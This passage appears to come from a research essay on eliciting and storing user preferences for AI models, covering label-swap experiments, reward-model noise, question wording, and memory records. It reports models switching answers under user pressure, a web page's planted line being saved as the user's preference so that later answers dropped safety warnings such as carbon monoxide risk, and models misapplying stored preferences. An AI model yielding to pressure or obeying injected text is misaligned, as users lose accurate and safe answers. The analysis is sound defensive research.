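Wu tested whether people who compare AI responses for training would notice if someone reversed their choices. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of responses and picked the better one in each pair. After some choices, a page showed the response they had selected and asked why they preferred it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it.

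Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page replaced it with a response stating that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that response as "specific and accurate".

The swap happened after people had compared the two responses and chosen one, so it tested whether they noticed a substitution and objected to it. The 91% figure is therefore not an error rate for ordinary labels. Someone with a clear preference could miss the swap by not rereading the response. The page also showed only one response, while many labelling tools keep both on the screen.

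The explanations people wrote support this more modest reading. Language models sorted them, and Wu then checked the results:

| What the explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The response shown in its place | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9% |

In about a third of cases, people described the response they had chosen, so some trace of the original judgment remained. In about a fifth, they clearly defended the one they had not chosen. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a better, though still imperfect, sign of trouble. If every pair had a right answer and everyone found it equally often, this rate would mean each person was right about two-thirds of the time. Some of the disagreement could also come from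 differences in taste.

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models after deliberately reversing some of the labels in 160,800 comparisons. The reward signal was the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this gap in a small model, and reversing 32.6% halved it in a larger one. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scores the preferred response higher, barely changed. The table shows the results for the small model.

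| Labels reversed at random | Loss of accuracy | Verdicts that differed from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why accuracy is so insensitive to reversed labels. If 90% of people prefer the first response in a pair, its score is about 2.2 higher than the second's. Reversing a sixth of the labels lowers the share to 77% and the difference to 1.2. Reversing a third lowers the difference to about 0.5. The first response still scores higher in each case, and accuracy measures only that. Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model ranked 11% of the pairs differently, but the changes corrected almost as many mistakes as they introduced.

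Smaller gaps make a reward model worse at picking good responses. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and used the model trained on unaltered labels to grade their picks. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were wrong, and disappeared when 50% were wrong. Even then, the scores the corrupted model gave its own picks rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

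Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest gaps in score or those with the smallest. Reversing the clear cases left the signal largely intact, while reversing the close calls nearly destroyed it. This matters for micro-queries because an assistant asks mostly about close calls, where wording also has the most influence. A shift of +1.0 in log-odds moves an even split to 73%, but a 95% majority only to 98%.

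Wu's test reversed every label in the chosen group, so it was harsher than a loaded question, which reverses only some. But random mistakes mostly shrink the gaps between options, while loaded wording pushes the mistakes in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't learn patterns that come only from a question's wording.

Replacing the human labellers with language models doesn't solve the problem. Wu told 15 models, in a neutral tone, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. When Wu instead said that the rejected response was much better and asked the models to reconsider, the typical model switched to it 91% of the time.

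### Changing the question to suit the model

A developer can add terms to a preference model until it describes how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed the question until people answered as the model assumed.

In one experiment, participants learned to steer a delivery vehicle around a grid. They lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then saw pairs of short paths and chose one path from each pair. A learning system has to assume some rule behind these choices. Two common rules are "partial return", which adds up the points earned on the path itself, and "regret", which measures how far the path falls short of the best possible driving.

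Partial return and regret can favour different paths. Suppose a vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. One path takes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. The other takes three moves towards the destination and scores −3, so partial return favours the first path. After the first path, the vehicle has 13 moves to go and will finish with 36 points. After the second, it has seven to go and will finish with 40, so regret favours the second.

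In the experiment closest to a micro-query, only the question changed. Nine people answered each version:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (the neutral version)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (aimed at partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (aimed at regret)

The second question made people's choices fit partial return slightly better than the neutral one did, a statistically significant difference. The third had a smaller effect on how well choices fit regret, and that effect could be due to chance. Systems trained on answers to the reworded questions learned to drive well more often, although the researchers judged this from graphs and didn't test it statistically.

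A follow-up with ten people per question added tunnels that sent the vehicle somewhere at random. Neither reworded question significantly moved answers towards the rule it targeted. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved answers towards a different rule, regret. So even researchers who choose a question for its effect can misjudge that effect.

Stronger measures worked better. Showing people each path's score under a rule, or training them to calculate that score, shifted their choices towards the rule. But when people trained on one game and then answered questions about another, only the training in partial return carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the training in regret didn't because calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out.

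The paper describes its method as changing how people express preferences, not their underlying values. That is fair for this experiment, because the participants had learned what a coin and a destination were worth before they saw any question. Asking about "immediate outcomes" in effect gave them a different question about the same points, and no reason to think that a coin was now worth more.

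Nobody has told the traveller how much an hour in an airport is worth. They may focus on the fare if the assistant asks "Which flight is better value?", but on arriving in good shape for the dinner if it asks "Which flight is the better decision?" On the construction view, the traveller has no stored value for that hour, so the question helps form one. On the basic-values view, the question might not change the traveller's wish to be rested, but it would still influence the rate at which they trade rest for money, which the assistant then uses. Choosing an option can also change how much people like it, and the delivery experiments didn't test for that.

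A more precise question can still help. "Which flight would leave you less tired?" is easier to interpret than "Which do you prefer?", and a traveller might have a firm answer. But the system shouldn't save that answer as a preference for Flight B, since the less tiring flight might not be worth $240 to them.

### When one answer becomes a standing preference

A model in training learns from many people's answers, so one odd answer makes little difference. But a stored preference comes from one person, possibly from one tap, and the assistant may apply it for months. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), many assistants put everything they remember about a user into the prompt for each new conversation. A note about flights is then in the prompt even when the user asks about medicine.

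Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, measured how one such note changes a model's answers. Five inexpensive models answered questions about 100 everyday decisions on subjects such as health, money and safety. For each question, the user needed to know two or three points, and two other language models checked whether the answer included them. Cahyono then added one line to the assistant's memory, "Prefers short, simple answers", and asked the same questions again.

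| Model | Answers missing a critical point, without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

With the note in place, between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing, so a user would have had no warning to object to.

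The note recorded a preference about the length of answers, but it also made some models decide for the user. Twenty of the questions depended on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. Without the note, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With it, Gemini did so 38% of the time and DeepSeek 33%.

Users didn't have to state the preference themselves. In another version, a user getting help with something unrelated mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually saved this as a general trait, and four of the five then left out critical points slightly more often, though some of the increase came from simply having had an earlier conversation. In a third version, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek always saved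 that line as the user's own wish for short answers without warnings, and 93% and 84% of their later answers, respectively, lacked a critical point. When one user asked where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain, Gemini replied "Under an eave or awning" and left out the danger of carbon monoxide.

Most of the omissions happened because the answers were shorter, but a short answer can still be safe. With only the milder note in memory, Gemini answered the question about the generator in 23 words and still told the user to keep it 20 feet from the house. Cahyono also had models list the essential points before they saw the user's profile, then write a simple answer that included them. In a demanding version of the test, this cut Gemini's incomplete answers from 68% to 44% and DeepSeek's from 47% to 19%.

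The study has limits. A language model wrote the scenarios, no expert in the subjects checked them, and when another model played the user, the planted line didn't lead it to make worse plans. People might also fill some gaps from their own knowledge. But a micro-query can easily lead to such a note. Anthropic's example question is "How should I format the output?", and a user who taps "Summary" wants one document summarized. An assistant that saves "prefers summaries" will apply that choice to everything else.

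### Preferences that belong to a situation

Many preferences hold only in certain situations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants to emphasize classical methods when writing a paper with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. The study built 756 histories of simulated users with preferences like these. A model read eight earlier conversations and had to work out what the user would want in a new one.

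None of the ten models tested got more than 49% of its inferences right or found more than 65% of what the user wanted. Scores rose by about 20 to 30 points when the researchers supplied only the earlier conversations about the same situation, so a large part of the difficulty was identifying which past answers were relevant. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst failures, 86% came from applying a preference from another situation.

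Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models still have the problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the user's stored preference and request were the same, but only one situation called for using the preference. In one example, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. In the first situation, they have plenty of credit on their wristband, and in the second, they can afford only the coffee from a self-serve urn.

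When the models chose from four prepared replies, seven of the eight handled both situations correctly in 54% to 66% of pairs. When they wrote their own replies, they did so in only 4% to 18% of pairs, and they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92%. Claude Opus 5 told the coffee drinker with little credit to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

These figures leave out replies that covered both possibilities, such as recommending one thing if the user is alone and another if they have company. A real user might find such a reply helpful, so the models may do somewhat better in practice than the figures suggest. Even so, the models were given the situation and usually followed the stored preference anyway. GPT-6 Astra did better with a stricter instruction but still applied the preference in both situations more than half the time.

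If an assistant has noted that a traveller "prefers shorter flights", adding "when travelling alone" may not be enough to stop it from applying that preference when the traveller books for a family of four. It would be safer to leave the note out of the prompt for that booking, which the assistant can do only if it stored the situation along with the answer.

### What a record should contain

Some recent memory systems store more than the preference itself. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each record has four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and its status. The status is "active", "superseded" if a later preference has replaced it, or "retracted" if the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. Such a system can record an order for oat milk as applying to one delivery, without changing every later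 order.

The extra fields helped only a little. Compared with a version that stored plain sentences, they raised accuracy on questions about users by 1.3 points with one model and 1.9 with another. On tasks such as placing an order, the plain-sentence version more often succeeded in all four attempts. Selecting records to suit the current request mattered far more. When the researchers withheld the request from the part of the system that writes the records, accuracy with the first model fell from about 54% to 40%. The fields may therefore be most useful to a program that decides which records the model sees.

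*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in software agents, requires every stored item to point to the original event it came from, such as a command's output or a person's feedback. If an item doesn't, the system can mark it for review and refuse to use it.

The problems described in this section suggest that a system should record at least five things besides the answer to a micro-query. The table shows them for the wedding guest, who answered the neutral version of the flight question.

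| Field | Example | Why the assistant needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | $1,140, 14 hours | Keeps what the guest chose separate from any conclusion about it |
| Question as asked | "Which flight would you prefer?" | Allows someone to check for loaded wording later |
| Options shown | $900 and 21 hours (listed first); $1,140 and 14 hours; "Either is fine"; "Not sure yet"; "Something else"; none ticked in advance | Shows what the guest turned down, and whether they accepted a default |
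| Context | Travelling alone, paying for the ticket, dinner on the evening of arrival | Stops the answer from steering other kinds of trip |
| Confidence | High for this booking, low for others | Prevents one tap from counting as a settled preference |
| Expiry date | The day after the return flight | Makes the assistant ask again or drop the record |

The application should fill in the question and the options in the record, because it displayed them and can copy them exactly. In Anthropic's format, the application already sends back the text of the question with the chosen label, so the main additions are the options and any default. Copying also protects against planted preferences, such as one written into a web page, because a program can reject a record that doesn't match a question the user answered.

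With these details, the assistant can draw a narrower conclusion. The guest paid $240 to save seven hours on a trip with a dinner at the end, which suggests that an hour was worth at least $34 to them that day. If the next trip offers a saving of seven hours for $900, the price is about $129 an hour. The record doesn't show whether the guest would pay that much, so the assistant should ask. If it had recorded only "prefers shorter flights", it would have chosen the faster flight without asking, perhaps wrongly.

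Confidence is the hardest field to fill in. Users' own ratings of how sure they are aren't reliable, because the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study felt just as strongly about preferences they later reversed. The assistant could instead estimate how often such an answer is right. In the earlier example, 70% of travellers cared more about price, and the "exhausting" question led 40% of those travellers to say yes anyway. Only 52% of the people who said yes really put time first, so the assistant would record 52% confidence. If a neutral question still swayed 10% of the travellers who cared more about price, the figure would be 81%. The assistant could raise its estimate when the traveller makes the same choice after a differently worded question, or pays for a faster flight on another website.

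An expiry date on a stored preference is useful because some preferences fade without the user saying so. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 combinations of a user profile and a subject over time. Interest kept returning in 77% of them and faded in 13%. The expiry date should depend on the preference. A preference for aisle seats might last a year, while a need to be awake for a dinner ends that night. When a record expires, the assistant should ask again without mentioning the old answer. Asking "You usually prefer shorter flights. Is that still right?" invites the user to agree with a description that may never have been accurate.

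Storing the question's wording and options with each answer also makes the answers safer to train on. A developer can then compare versions of a question, estimate how much each one sways people, and leave out answers to loaded questions. If the system stored only "prefers shorter flights", the developer couldn't remove the question's influence from the data later.

A drawback of detailed records is that they reveal more about a person's life than short notes do. This one shows that the guest travelled alone, what they paid and when they were due home. Users should be able to see and delete such records. Many answers don't need one, and the assistant can often discard the question and answer once it has booked the flight.
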